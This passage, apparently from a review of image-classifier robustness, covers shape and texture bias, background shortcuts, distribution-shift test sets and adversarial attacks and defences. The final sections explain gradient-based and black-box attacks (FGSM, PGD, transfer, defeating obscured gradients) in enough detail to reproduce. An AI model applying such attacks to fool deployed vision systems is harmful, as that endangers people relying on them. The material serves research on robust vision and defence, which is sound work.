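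Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, weakened one cue at a time instead. They disrupted global shape by cutting each picture into a 3×3 grid and shuffling the pieces. A 6×6 grid, with pieces about 37 pixels wide, also disrupted local shape, such as the outline of an ear. They reduced texture with a filter that smooths surfaces but keeps strong edges, and removed colour by converting the pictures to greyscale. The table shows how much of its original accuracy each network kept.

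| | Global shape disrupted | Local shape disrupted | Texture reduced | Colour removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | 97% | 76% | 98% | 100% |
| ResNet-50, standard training | 83% | 28% | 80% | 92% |
| ResNet-50, modern recipe | 94% | 62% | 87% | 95% |
| EfficientNet | 87% | 24% | 89% | 99% |
| ConvNeXt V2 | 95% | 65% | 93% | 97% |
| Vision transformer | 93% | 64% | 92% | 98% |

The standard ResNet-50 lost almost three quarters of its accuracy on the 6×6 shuffle, which leaves the texture inside each piece intact, so it needs more than texture. Training the same design with the modern recipe from *ResNet strikes back* more than doubled the accuracy it kept and brought it close to the vision transformer.

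Both results can hold for the same network, because the conflict experiment tests which cue is stronger, and the suppression experiment tests whether the network can classify the image correctly without that cue. Suppose a network adds up points for each class, and a cat's fur gives "cat" 3 points while its shape gives 2. Without the fur, "cat" still wins with 2 points, so the network seems not to need texture. If elephant skin replaces the fur, "elephant" wins by 3 points to 2, so the network seems to rely on texture.

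The studies also define texture and shape differently. Geirhos and colleagues count a picture full of bottles as a "bottle texture", although each bottle has an outline. Burgert and colleagues object that such textures contain local shape and colour. They also object that style transfer strengthens the texture cue by spreading the texture over the background as well as the object. They add that the human participants answered by clicking on icons that showed outlines, which may have biased them towards shape.

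Their own method also has weaknesses. Shuffling creates artificial edges between the pieces, and the smoothing filter removes only about half of the fine detail. The modern recipe may also have an unfair advantage, because it pastes parts of one training image into another, which is a little like shuffling. Both studies still suggest that older convolutional networks depend heavily on local detail and much less on the overall arrangement of an object, but the evidence doesn't justify calling that detail "texture".

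Training on the painted images did make networks more robust, but it is less clear why. Burgert and colleagues cite research suggesting that such images can help even without strengthening a network's preference for shape. They also found that ResNet-50s trained on satellite images relied more on texture, while those trained on several kinds of medical image relied more on colour. A training method meant to encourage the use of shape may therefore not help with farmland or skin lesions.

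### Misleading backgrounds

Networks can also rely on things outside the object. The usual test is Waterbirds, a dataset made by cutting birds out of photographs and pasting them onto new backgrounds. The network must tell waterbirds from landbirds. In the training images, most waterbirds appear on water and most landbirds on land, so the background usually indicates the correct label.

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (Setpal and Liu, 2026) reports that a fine-tuned ResNet-50 correctly classified 98% of birds in their usual surroundings but only 41% of birds on the wrong background, which is below the 50% expected from random guessing. If 95% of the test images had matching backgrounds, the average accuracy would still be about 95% (0.95 × 98 + 0.05 × 41 ≈ 95.2). Researchers therefore report worst-group accuracy, the lowest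 accuracy among the four combinations of bird type and background.

Setpal and Liu changed the loss so that a network gains nothing from the background. In a ResNet, the score for each class is a sum of contributions from the positions of the last feature map. The method subtracts the contributions to a rival class from those to the correct class, which shows how much each position favours the correct answer. With two classes, and background contributions that all point the same way, the losses are

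ordinary loss = log(1 + e^(−object − background))

new loss = log(1 + e^(−object + |background|))

Suppose the object contributes 2 in favour of the right answer. If the background adds 1, the ordinary loss falls from 0.13 to 0.05, so training leads the network to use the background. The new loss instead rises from 0.13 to 0.31, and the network can avoid this penalty only by reducing the background's contribution to zero.

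Training requires a mask that separates each object from its background, but a rough one from an existing segmentation network is enough, and the trained classifier doesn't need a mask. Setpal and Liu report better robustness on Waterbirds and several other datasets, including ImageNet. The penalty may not remove all information about the background, though, because the receptive field of a position on the object usually extends well beyond the object. Ignoring the background also reduces accuracy where the background is a reliable clue.

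Another remedy, which takes less computation, is to retrain only the last layer. *HSFM* (Yazdan Parast, Islam and colleagues, 2026) builds on earlier findings that when a network fails on Waterbirds, its backbone often still encodes useful information about the bird, but its final layer gives the background too much weight. The method freezes the backbone, finds the validation images with the highest loss in each class, and adjusts the feature values of some training examples so that a final layer trained on them does better on those images. This takes a few minutes on one GPU. It can't help if the backbone never learned to recognise the bird, and it needs validation images that reveal the problem.

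Networks also learn shortcuts from unedited images. In CelebA, a set of celebrity portraits, most of the blond people are women, so a network can learn to use gender as a clue to hair colour. In X-rays, a network can use a hospital's mark as a similar shortcut.

### Same score, different behaviour

If each kind of bird almost always appears against the same kind of background in the training images, a network can score well by using either the bird or the background. The training data do not determine which one it will learn to use. D'Amour and colleagues called this problem underspecification in 2020. They trained networks that differed only in the random seed, the number that fixes choices such as the starting weights. The networks scored almost alike on the standard test but differed more on stress tests such as corrupted images.

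Wightman and colleagues trained 100 ResNet-50s with different seeds, and all scored within half a point of each other on ImageNet. Such similar scores do not show that the networks would behave alike in fog, which complicates the usual practice of choosing a network by its standard score. A stress test result also applies only to the trained copy that was tested. A company that retrains its network needs to repeat the test, even if the code, data and standard score are unchanged.

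### Detectors and segmenters

Most experiments of this kind use classifiers. *SEMSEGBENCH & DETECBENCH* extends them to 76 segmentation networks and 61 detectors, with 6,139 evaluations in all. A network's main score for corruptions is its worst result on any of them at the middle severity. The paper also tests the detectors on corruptions that take depth into account, so fog, for example, can hide distant objects more than near ones.

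Networks that did better on clean images generally did better on corrupted ones too, and this pattern was clearer for detectors than for segmenters. DeepLab v3 was among the segmenters that did poorly on corrupted images, and even InternImage, the most robust segmenter, lost a lot of accuracy. The detectors failed almost completely on some kinds of motion blur and fog but did reasonably well on most other corruptions.

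Segmenters with transformer backbones were clearly more robust than those with convolutional ones. Transformers also did best among the detectors, but detectors with a ConvNeXt backbone came close. The benchmark mostly compares ready-made networks that differ in more than their backbones, so it does not show how much of the advantage comes from attention. Size alone explains little of the advantage, since the number of weights was only moderately related to robustness.

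The benchmark also includes adversarial attacks. When an attack could change each pixel by up to 8/255 and used 20 steps to compute the perturbation, nearly every segmenter failed completely, so the results could not be used to compare them. Some large segmenters resisted better when the attack limited the total change instead of the change to each pixel. Among detectors, accuracy on clean images did not predict performance under attack well. TOOD resisted attacks fairly well with a transformer backbone but was among the weakest detectors with a ConvNeXt backbone, although it coped well with corruptions. A network that passes a corruption test may therefore still fail under attack, so corruptions and attacks need separate tests.

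### Artificial and real weather

The relevance of these results to driving depends on how well artificial weather represents real weather. In *Are Synthetic Corruptions A Reliable Proxy For Real-World Corruptions?*, Agnihotri, Schader and colleagues (2025) took segmenters trained on Cityscapes and tested them on images with artificial weather and on real images from ACDC, a collection of street scenes in fog, rain and snow and at night. A correlation of 1 would mean that scores on the artificial images predict scores on the real ones perfectly, and 0 would mean that the two have no linear relation.

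| Artificial corruption | Real condition | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Average of all 15 | Average of ACDC | 0.76 |
| Snow | Snow | 0.87 |
| Frost | Fog | 0.68 |
| Fog | Fog | 0.35 |
| Brightness | Night | 0.27 |

Artificial frost predicted performance in real fog better than artificial fog did. ImageNet-C's fog is a random cloudy pattern that doesn't depend on distance, whereas real fog hides a car 100 metres away more than one 10 metres away. The brightness corruption imitates changes in daylight but not the headlights, glare and camera noise that come with night.

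Agnihotri and colleagues conclude that artificial corruptions are a reliable substitute when comparing networks. That is reasonable for a researcher ranking many designs by their average robustness. But a car maker needs to know how many pedestrians a particular network will miss in fog, which can't be worked out from a correlation. If every network lost 5 points in artificial fog and 30 in real fog, the correlation would be perfect, but the artificial test would badly understate the danger.

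### How often the change occurs

Altering one thing at a time gives strong evidence about causes. The bird in a Waterbirds picture is the same on land and on water, so a different answer must come from the new background, or from some flaw in the pasting. The accuracy of a network in use also depends on how often each condition occurs:

accuracy in use = sum over conditions of (share of images in that condition × accuracy in that condition)

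A network that is 95% accurate in clear weather, 60% in fog and 40% in snow would be 94.3% accurate overall in a town with fog 2% of the time and no snow. In a mountain village with fog 10% of the time and snow 20%, it would be 80.5% accurate, although its benchmark score would be the same. ImageNet-C gives its 15 corruptions equal weight, although frosted glass affects few cameras as often as poor light does.

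Real conditions also occur together, such as snow at night on a dirty lens, and the accuracy under each one alone does not give the accuracy under the combination. The formula leaves out any condition that nobody thought to list. An engineer can estimate the shares only from images or weather records from the place where the system will be used.

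## Tests on newly collected images

Altering a photograph doesn't change the object, its pose or the camera angle. To test networks with changes in these too, researchers collect new photographs for the same task and run existing networks on them without further training. Accuracy usually falls, by from a few percentage points to more than 40.

### A second ImageNet test set

By 2019, researchers had been comparing networks on the same ImageNet validation images for almost ten years. They had also used those scores to choose designs and training settings, so the networks could have become tuned to those images. To check this, Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built a second test set, ImageNetV2, in the same way as the first (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019).

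The researchers searched Flickr for photographs uploaded in about the same period as the originals. Workers on Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small paid tasks, then saw grids of 48 images and ticked those that showed a given class. The share of workers who tick an image is its selection frequency. The grids also contained original ImageNet images, so the researchers could measure selection frequencies for those too. For each class, they picked ten new images with selection frequencies that matched those of the originals, which gave 10,000 new images in all.

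Accuracy on the new images was 11 to 14 percentage points lower. With a test set of this size, chance explains only about one point of the drop. Tuning to the old images is also an unlikely cause, because later networks should then have lost the most accuracy, but they lost slightly less than earlier ones. The ranking hardly changed. The best network on the old images came third on the new ones, and the fourth-best came first. Recht and colleagues could not rule out a form of tuning that lowers every network's accuracy by the same amount.

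They concluded that the new images were slightly harder, and gave a simple model of how this could lower every score but preserve the ranking. Each network has a skill s, and the difficulty of the images follows a bell curve with mean μ and standard deviation σ. The model then gives

accuracy = Φ((s − μ) / √(σ² + 1))

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. If the new images have a higher μ and the same σ, then z falls by the same amount for every network. ResNet-152's original accuracy of 78.3% corresponds to z = 0.78. Subtracting 0.33 gives 0.45, or an accuracy of 67.4%. The same subtraction comes within about a point of the measured result for very different systems:

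| System | Original images | New images | Predicted by subtracting 0.33 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hand-designed features | 35.1% | 24.1% | 23.8% |
| AlexNet | 56.5% | 44.0% | 43.4% |
| VGG, 19 layers | 74.2% | 61.9% | 62.5% |
| ResNet-152 | 78.3% | 67.0% | 67.4% |
| PNASNet | 82.9% | 72.2% | 73.2% |

Recht and colleagues offer the model as an illustration, not as the true explanation. It also leaves open what made the images harder.

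### The dispute over selection

Part of the answer is how the team chose the images. It drew two more test sets from the same pool of candidates, using images that more workers had ticked.

| Choice of new images | Average selection frequency | Average change in top-1 accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Matched to ImageNet | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Ticked by at least 70% of workers | 85% | −3.2 points |
| The ten most often ticked in each class | 93% | +2.1 points |

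The team had checked the labels in all three sets by hand, yet accuracy differed by 14 points between the easiest and the hardest.

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) argued in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that even the matched set was harder than ImageNet, because about ten workers per image give only a noisy estimate of its selection frequency. Suppose workers tick clear images 90% of the time and ambiguous ones 60% of the time, and that 900 of 1,000 Flickr candidates are ambiguous, compared with 100 of 1,000 ImageNet images. Among the images ticked by eight out of ten workers, 109 of the 128 from Flickr would be ambiguous, but only 12 of the 186 from ImageNet. Matching images by number of ticks would therefore often pair a clear ImageNet image with an ambiguous Flickr one.

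When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original images and 80.7% for the new ones. After a statistical correction for the remaining noise, the average drop in accuracy shrank from 11.7 points to 3.6, plus or minus 1.5. Two simpler corrections left drops of 5.7 and 4.6 points. The exact figure depends on the statistical model, but selection probably explains at least half of the drop.

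The correction also removed the apparent advantage of later networks. Each extra point on ImageNet now came with roughly one extra point on the new images, instead of 1.1. There was still no sign that years of reusing the test set had made progress on it worthless. But it is a concern for anyone who wants to use a classifier that accuracy depends so much on how images are selected, because nobody removes the ambiguous images from those a car or a hospital collects.

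### ObjectNet

ImageNetV2, like ImageNet, tends to show objects in typical poses and places. In *ObjectNet*, Barbu, Mayo and colleagues (2019) tried to avoid this. They paid nearly 6,000 people to photograph objects in their own homes. A phone app randomly chose which of four rooms each person should use, which of 50 rotations to give the object, and whether to photograph it from above, from the side or at an angle, so a chair might lie on its back in a bathroom. After checking the images, the team kept 50,000, showing 313 kinds of object, 113 of which are also ImageNet classes.

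On those 113 classes, six networks from AlexNet to PNASNet scored 40 to 45 points lower than on ImageNet. ResNet-152 got only 29% right. Retraining its last layer raised this to 39% with eight ObjectNet images per class and to 50% with 64, so a few examples of the new conditions did not solve the problem.

Barbu and colleagues attribute most of the drop to their controls. Accuracy differed between the best and worst conditions by about 15 points for rooms, 20 for rotations and 15 for viewpoints. They ranked the conditions separately for each class before averaging, so chance accounts for part of these gaps. With about 40 pictures per class in each room, chance alone would put more than 10 points between the best and worst of four rooms. The overall drop is far too large to be due to chance, but the gaps are not a reliable measure of how much each control contributed to it.

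Clutter also accounted for some of the drop in accuracy. Borji (2020), in *ObjectNet Dataset*, drew a box around the labelled object in each of the 18,574 relevant images and gave the networks only the contents of the box. Accuracy rose by 20 to 30 points in his tests, and from 27% to 70% for bananas. It was 10 to 15 points higher than the originally published scores, which came from different code, but still far below accuracy on ImageNet. Networks might not have this help in use, because someone or something has to find the object before the image can be cropped.

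Seven people in a trial named the objects in ObjectNet pictures with about 95% accuracy, but their task was easier because they could list everything they saw.

### Cameras, hospitals and satellites

Camera traps, which biologists leave outdoors to photograph passing animals, allow a cleaner test of how a change of place affects a classifier. Each camera stays still, so the background is almost the same in every picture, and no photographer chooses the picture. *Recognition in Terra Incognita* (Beery, Van Horn and Perona, 2018) used 57,868 images from 20 sites in the American Southwest. The researchers trained an Inception-v3 network, another convolutional classifier, on pictures from ten sites, then tested it on pictures taken on other days at those sites and on pictures from nine new sites.

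| Input | Error at training sites | Error at new sites |
|---|---|---|
| Whole image | 19.1% | 41.0% |
| Cropped to the animal | 8.1% | 19.6% |

The old and new sites had a similar mix of species overall, so species mix probably does not explain the difference in errors. Cropping the images to a box around the animal halved the errors but did not narrow the relative gap, and the network still made more than twice as many errors at new sites as at old ones. The scenery around the animal is therefore unlikely to be the whole cause. Lighting, camera type and the scenery left inside the box also differ between sites.

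Images from another region also include species that were not in the network's training data. *Efficient Pipeline for Camera Trap Image Review* (Beery, Morris and Yang, 2019) proposes finding the animals with a general detector and then training a classifier on a small set of labelled local images. This makes sense because detection had worsened less than classification at new sites. Researchers are still working on the regional problem, and *WildIng* (2026) uses the Southwest pictures together with others from the African savanna.

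WILDS, the collection by Koh and colleagues, allows similar tests for other uses. Its wildlife dataset has 203,029 pictures from 323 cameras. A standard network's F1 score, averaged over species, was 47.0% at the cameras used for training and 31.0% at new ones. Another dataset, Camelyon17, has 455,954 small pieces of tissue slides from five hospitals, and the network classifies each by whether it contains a tumour. Accuracy was 93.2% at the three hospitals that supplied training images and 70.3% at the test hospital.

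The satellite dataset varies the year as well as the place. The network was trained on images taken before 2013. On other images from those years, it scored 59.7% on average and 58.3% in its worst region, so testing on them did not reveal the large regional gap that appeared in later images. On images from 2016 onwards, average accuracy fell only to 53.0%, but accuracy in the worst region, Africa, fell to 32.8%.

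### Accuracy on the line

Plotting each network's accuracy on the new images against its accuracy on the old images often gives points close to a line. Miller and colleagues called this pattern "accuracy on the line" in 2021, after finding it for variants of ImageNet and CIFAR-10 and for the satellite and wildlife images in WILDS. The fit is usually better after rescaling both accuracies to z values, as in the difficulty model above.

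The line makes it possible to ask whether a method adds robustness or just accuracy. Taori, Dave and colleagues (2020), in *Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification*, define a network's effective robustness as its height above the line:

effective robustness = accuracy on new images − accuracy that the line predicts

For ImageNetV2, the straight line that Recht and colleagues fitted is

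predicted accuracy = 1.11 × ImageNet accuracy − 20.2

Suppose network A scores 80% on ImageNet and 71% on ImageNetV2. The line predicts 68.6% on ImageNetV2, so A's effective robustness is 2.4 points. Network B scores 86% and 75%. The line predicts 75.3%, so B's effective robustness is −0.3 points. B is still the better choice for images like these, because it is right more often on both sets. Effective robustness is useful for finding out which research methods help, but it can mislead someone choosing a network.

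The pattern has exceptions. Miller and colleagues found it weaker for Camelyon17 and for some artificial corruptions, such as noise. Teney and colleagues later found that on Camelyon17, accuracy on new data can fall as accuracy on old data rises. They argued that earlier studies had missed this because they compared too narrow a range of models. On ImageNet-A, the line has a sharp bend. The dataset contains only photographs that a ResNet-50 got wrong, so networks less accurate than ResNet-50 score close to zero. Above that accuracy, scores rise very quickly.

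In 2025 Salaudeen and colleagues found that most of the popular benchmarks they examined show accuracy on the line, and concluded that these are poor tests of whether a network relies on shortcuts. A network that relies on a shortcut can score better on the old images by using it more, but this should lower its score on images where the shortcut stops working. If both scores always rise together, the benchmark probably doesn't include cases where using the shortcut more lowers accuracy. The measured drops are real, but a network that does well on ImageNetV2 could still fail badly on a cow at the beach if it has learned to recognise cows by the grass around them.

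### What raises effective robustness

Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models, including 86 that used a method meant to improve robustness. Almost none of these methods gave effective robustness on newly collected datasets. Effective robustness to artificial corruptions had a correlation of only 0.24 with effective robustness on ImageNetV2, and for adversarial perturbations the correlation was −0.05.

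This seems to conflict with the correlation of 0.76 that Agnihotri and colleagues found between networks' scores in artificial and real bad weather. But they compared plain scores, which can rise together just because some networks are better at everything, whereas Taori and colleagues removed the effect of ordinary accuracy. Real fog also resembles artificial fog more than a new set of Flickr photographs does.

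Networks trained on adversarial perturbations did have effective robustness in one kind of test, which takes the worst result among neighbouring video frames. Their effective robustness averaged 6.7 points on one video dataset. Yet the ResNet-50s trained this way were 8.5 points less accurate on the worst frames than ordinary ResNet-50s. They beat the accuracy predicted for them only because the prediction is based on ordinary accuracy, which had fallen so much.

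More training data helped most, but only slightly and not always. A ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 classes lay 2.1 points above the ImageNetV2 line, while a ResNet-101 trained on 300 million images lay 0.2 points below it. When Taori and colleagues trained on smaller random subsets of ImageNet, accuracy fell but effective robustness did not change. The content of the data therefore seemed to matter more than the amount.

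A much larger gain came in 2021 with CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained on 400 million captioned images from the web. CLIP learns to match pictures to text, and classifies a photograph by checking which description, such as "a photo of a dog", fits best. It can do this without training on ImageNet's labels. OpenAI compared its best CLIP model with a ResNet-101 of the same ImageNet accuracy.

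| Test images | ResNet-101 | CLIP |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 76.2% | 76.2% |
| ImageNetV2 | 64.3% | 70.1% |
| ObjectNet | 32.6% | 72.3% |
| Sketches of ImageNet classes | 25.2% | 60.2% |

The ImageNetV2 line predicts 64.4% for both, so CLIP's effective robustness there is 5.7 points. On ObjectNet the difference is about 40 points.

CLIP differed from the ResNet in its use of captions, training method, size and data. In 2022 Fang and colleagues tested some of these differences separately. They trained a CLIP-style model on ImageNet photographs with their original Flickr captions, and it was no more robust than an ordinary classifier. They also trained a model on a varied collection of web photographs without using the captions, and it was about as robust as CLIP-style models trained on the same photographs. This is good evidence that the gain in robustness comes from the variety of the images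 and not from the language.

As with ImageNet-C, a model trained on web pictures may have already seen images similar to the new test images. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found in 2024 that CLIP models did much worse on drawings and paintings when these were missing from the training data. Shi and colleagues showed in 2023 that much of CLIP's effective robustness disappears if the line also accounts for accuracy on images like those CLIP trained on. Users may not care whether a model generalises or has seen something similar before, as long as it works, but a hospital or factory whose images are rare on the web can't count on the same benefit.

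Another approach is to adapt a network to a new site through self-learning, in which the network trains on its own predictions for unlabelled local images. *If your data distribution shifts, use self-learning* (2021) reports that this helped on Camelyon17 but not on the satellite images. The hospital's images all differ from the training data in one systematic way, while the satellite test sets mix regions that differ in many ways.

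### Convolution, attention and rotation

Several studies have reported that vision transformers are more robust than convolutional networks, but they often compared models that were trained differently. In 2021 Bai and colleagues gave a ResNet-50 and the transformer DeiT-S closely matched training. The transformer's supposed advantage against adversarial perturbations disappeared once the ResNet was trained with the transformer's recipe. But the transformer stayed ahead under distribution shift, which they attributed to attention. One of their tests was ImageNet-A, which puts a ResNet-50 at a disadvantage by design.

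In 2022, Pinto and colleagues compared stronger convolutional networks, including ConvNeXt, with transformers pre-trained on similar data. ConvNeXt was as robust as the transformers and sometimes more so, but neither family was consistently more robust. The same year, a group that included Bai made a convolutional network as robust as a transformer by adopting design changes also found in ConvNeXt, such as larger filters. Attention therefore isn't necessary for this level of robustness, although the older ResNets are probably at a disadvantage.

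Another approach builds more symmetry into the convolution. Hölzl, Rueckert and Kaissis (2026), in *Benefit of Structured Representations*, made a version of ConvNeXt that applies each filter in four orientations, a quarter-turn apart. Rotating the image by 90 degrees then only rotates the feature maps and changes their order. Sharing filters also reduces the number of weights to about a sixth. Hölzl et al. trained this network and an ordinary ConvNeXt from scratch on several datasets and tested both on images from other sources.

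| Training images → new images | Lead on the original dataset | Lead on the new images |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs → dogs from another collection | 15.2 points | 15.3 points |
| Tissue slides → Camelyon17 | 1.8 points | 2.3 points |
| Scenes → scenes from another collection | 2.7 points | 1.5 points |

The network with rotating filters leads by about as much on the new images as on the original datasets. The accuracy gained from the filters therefore carried over, but there is little sign of extra robustness. The benefit also shrinks as the training set grows. In a fourth test, with both networks trained on ImageNet, the ordinary ConvNeXt was 4.5 points better on ImageNetV2. The design looks useful in a fairly narrow case, when someone has a few thousand labelled images and no suitable pre-trained network.

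### From one new site to the next

A new test set can differ from the original in many ways at once, so it can show that accuracy falls without showing why. The tissue slides in Camelyon17 differ between hospitals in staining, scanning and patients, so the drop in accuracy from 93.2% to 70.3% isn't enough to identify what to fix. An engineer who suspects the stain could recolour the slides and test again, which combines a new test set with the altered images of the previous section.

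A test at one new hospital is also a poor guide to accuracy at the next. Koh and colleagues set aside another hospital for choosing between models, where the same kind of network scored 84.9%. Someone who had tested only at that hospital would have expected a loss of 8 points elsewhere, when the loss could have been 23. Labelling more slides from the same hospital would not have helped, because the uncertainty comes from having so few hospitals. Retraining with different random seeds also changed accuracy at the test hospital, with a standard deviation of about 6 points.

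Conditions at a single site also change over time. Beery, Van Horn and Perona put alternate days into the training and test sets for their camera-trap test. Splitting the pictures at a single date made the task harder, because the vegetation and the animals changed with the seasons. Their 19% error at familiar sites therefore applies to a network trained on images from the same site and time of year.

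## Attacks computed in software

Unlike noise, fog and new photographs, attacks are designed to make a network fail. An attacker who has the network's weights can use them to compute a change to an image that causes an error, and for an ordinary network a change too small to see is almost always enough. Adversarial training, the defence that has held up best, gives only partial protection and usually lowers accuracy on ordinary images.

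### The discovery

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, looked for the smallest change r that makes a network give an image x a particular wrong label:

minimise the size of r, such that the network gives x + r the chosen label and every pixel stays in its valid range

An exact solution is hard to find, so the attack uses an optimisation program that lowers the loss for the chosen label while keeping the change r small. It succeeded on every image tested. AlexNet labelled a series of altered photographs "ostrich", although the average change was less than two steps on the brightness scale from 0 to 255.

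Random noise does far less damage than computed changes. On MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, computed changes with an average size of about 0.06 (on a scale from 0 to 1) reduced accuracy to zero. Random noise about 16 times as strong made the digits hardly readable, but accuracy was still 51%. Harmful changes must be rare among all possible small changes, so a test with random noise is unlikely to find them.

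The best-known example is a photograph of a panda in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy, 2014). GoogLeNet, the winner of that year's ImageNet challenge, labelled it "panda" with 57.7% confidence. After each pixel value was changed by about the smallest amount that an ordinary image file can record, the network labelled the image "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence, according to the survey *Adversarial Examples* (2018). Any confidence threshold high enough to reject the wrong label would also have rejected the correct one.

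### One step or many

Goodfellow and colleagues made the panda image with the fast gradient sign method, which needs only one gradient:

altered image = x + ε · sign(∇L)

Here ∇L shows, for each pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss. The sign function keeps only the direction, so every pixel moves by the full budget ε. If three pixels have values of 100, 150 and 200 and gradients of 0.3, −0.01 and 0.002, a budget of 8 changes them to 108, 142 and 208. Each change has a small effect, but the effects add up over the many thousands of pixels in an image.

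This would be the best possible attack if the loss rose in a straight line. In a deep network the gradient changes along the step, so one long step can miss. *Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018), another survey, describes a test on ImageNet in which the error stayed between 63% and 69% as the budget increased from 2 to 32. Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, point out that the method was designed to be fast, and that repeating it in smaller steps works better.

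The repeated form is projected gradient descent (PGD). It starts from a random change δ within the budget and repeats

δ ← clip(δ + α · sign(∇L at x + δ))

where α is the step size and "clip" cuts each entry of δ back to between −ε and ε. With a budget of 8, seven steps of 2 could move a pixel by 14, so the attack can reach the limit and still have steps left to change direction.

Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, tested these attacks on a network they had trained to resist them. Its accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 56.1% under the one-step attack, 50.0% under seven steps of PGD and 45.8% under twenty. Accuracy measured under a particular attack is therefore an upper limit on the network's true robust accuracy, since a better attack can lower it.

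### Transfer between networks

An attack computed on one network often works on another, probably because networks trained for the same task learn similar functions, so a change that raises the loss of one tends to raise the loss of the other. Szegedy and colleagues trained small networks on separate halves of MNIST. Changes of size 0.06 computed on one network gave the other an error of 5.9%, compared with 2.4% for noise of the same size. At size 0.1, the error was 43%, compared with 2.7% for noise.

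Keeping the weights secret helps. Mądry and colleagues' network was 50.0% accurate under a seven-step attack that used its own weights. Its accuracy was 64.2% when the attack used the weights of a separately trained copy instead, and 86.0% when it used a copy with ordinary training, close to the network's 87.3% on clean images. The protection depends on how well the attacker can imitate the target, which the defender usually doesn't know.

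Some attackers can also learn enough to fool the target by sending it images and reading its answers. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (2018) describes such an attack, which made Google Cloud Vision, a commercial image-labelling service, label a picture of skiers as a dog. The attack could change each pixel value by up to 0.1 of the brightness range, about three times the usual limit of 8/255, so it was less subtle than most attacks in the literature.

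### Adversarial training

The obvious defence is to add attacked images to the training set. When Goodfellow and colleagues did this with their one-step attack on MNIST, the error under that attack fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. But Mądry and colleagues found that with large perturbation budgets, networks trained this way resisted the one-step attack but had no resistance to PGD.

They proposed training against the worst change within the budget:

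min over weights θ of the average, over images x with labels y, of [ max over δ within the budget of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack and the outer minimum is the training. For CIFAR-10, the training loop was as follows.

1. Take a batch of images and add a random change to each, within a budget of 8.
2. Run seven steps of PGD, with a step size of 2, to raise the loss.
3. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the weights, using the altered images and their original labels.
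4. Update the weights, and compute fresh attacks for the next batch.

Step 3 treats the altered images as fixed, although changing the weights also changes which attack is worst. Danskin's theorem justifies this shortcut when the loss is smooth and the attack is the worst one. Neither condition quite holds for these networks, but in the experiments the loss under attack fell steadily.

Each attack step needs its own forward and backward pass through the network. In *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024) estimate that a ten-step attack makes a training step take about nine times as much computation. The network also has to be large. When Mądry and colleagues trained small networks against PGD, some ended up assigning every image to the same class.

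Their large network, a widened ResNet, classified 87.3% of clean images correctly, compared with 95.2% after ordinary training, so its error rate more than doubled.

### Why so many defences failed

Many researchers looked for defences that needed less computation, but for several years most of those they reported as successful did not work. To show that a defence works, its designers have to rule out every attack within the budget, but they can test only some of them. They also have little incentive to search hard for an attack that breaks their own defence.

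A defence can stop a gradient attack by making the gradient useless, without making the network more robust. For example, a program might round pixel values coarsely before they reach the network. A tiny change to a pixel then usually leaves the rounded value the same, so the gradient is zero and PGD has no direction to follow. Images that fool the network still exist, and an attacker who finds one another way will succeed.

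Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined nine defences from that year's ICLR, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obscured gradients, of three kinds:

- the gradient is missing or wrong, as with rounding
- the defence makes random choices, so the gradient differs each time
- the computation is so deep that the gradient vanishes or explodes

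For the first kind, they ran the defence normally but computed the gradient as if the step with no useful gradient passed its input through unchanged, which is roughly true of rounding. For the second, they averaged the gradient over many random draws. For the third, they rewrote the problem in variables that avoid the deep computation. They broke six of the seven defences completely, reducing accuracy to between 0% and 9%, and partly broke the seventh. Mądry and colleagues' adversarial training was one of the two defences that did not obscure gradients, and its accuracy under attack was 47%.

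The designers could have noticed the problem from warning signs that Athalye and colleagues list, which are results that should be impossible if the attack works properly. For example, a one-step attack should not succeed more often than one that takes many steps, an attacker without the weights should not do better than one who has them, and an attacker allowed to change the image by any amount should always succeed, since it can replace the whole image.

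Gradients can also vanish by accident. If the correct class has a score of 200 and the only other class has 0, softmax gives the other class a probability of about 10⁻⁸⁷. The usual 32-bit numbers can't represent a value that small, so it is stored as zero, the gradient is also zero, and the attack fails. Dividing both scores by 100 doesn't change the predicted class, but it raises the other class's probability to 0.12, and the attack works again. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, found this problem in a published defence and exposed it by rescaling the scores.

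### AutoAttack and RobustBench

Croce and Hein's remedy was a standard test, AutoAttack, which runs four attacks without any manual tuning. Two are versions of PGD that halve their step size when progress stalls. One of these replaces the usual loss with

−(score of the correct class − highest other score) / (highest score − third-highest score)

For scores of 200, 150 and 100 this is −50/100, or −0.5, and dividing all the scores by 100 does not change it. The third attack also uses gradients, but differently. The fourth, Square Attack, uses none, so a defence cannot stop it just by obscuring gradients. An image counts as robust only if the network classifies it correctly under all four.

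Croce and Hein retested more than 50 models from 35 papers. AutoAttack, or a slightly more expensive version of it, gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper in all but one case, and for 13 models the drop was more than 10 points. They offered it as a minimum test for new defences, and it became the standard for RobustBench, a public leaderboard. The CIFAR-10 table, with a budget of 8/255, includes these networks:

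| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.8% | 0.0% |
| Mądry and colleagues' method | 87.1% | 44.0% |
| Best of 2020 | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| Best of 2023 | 93.3% | 71.1% |
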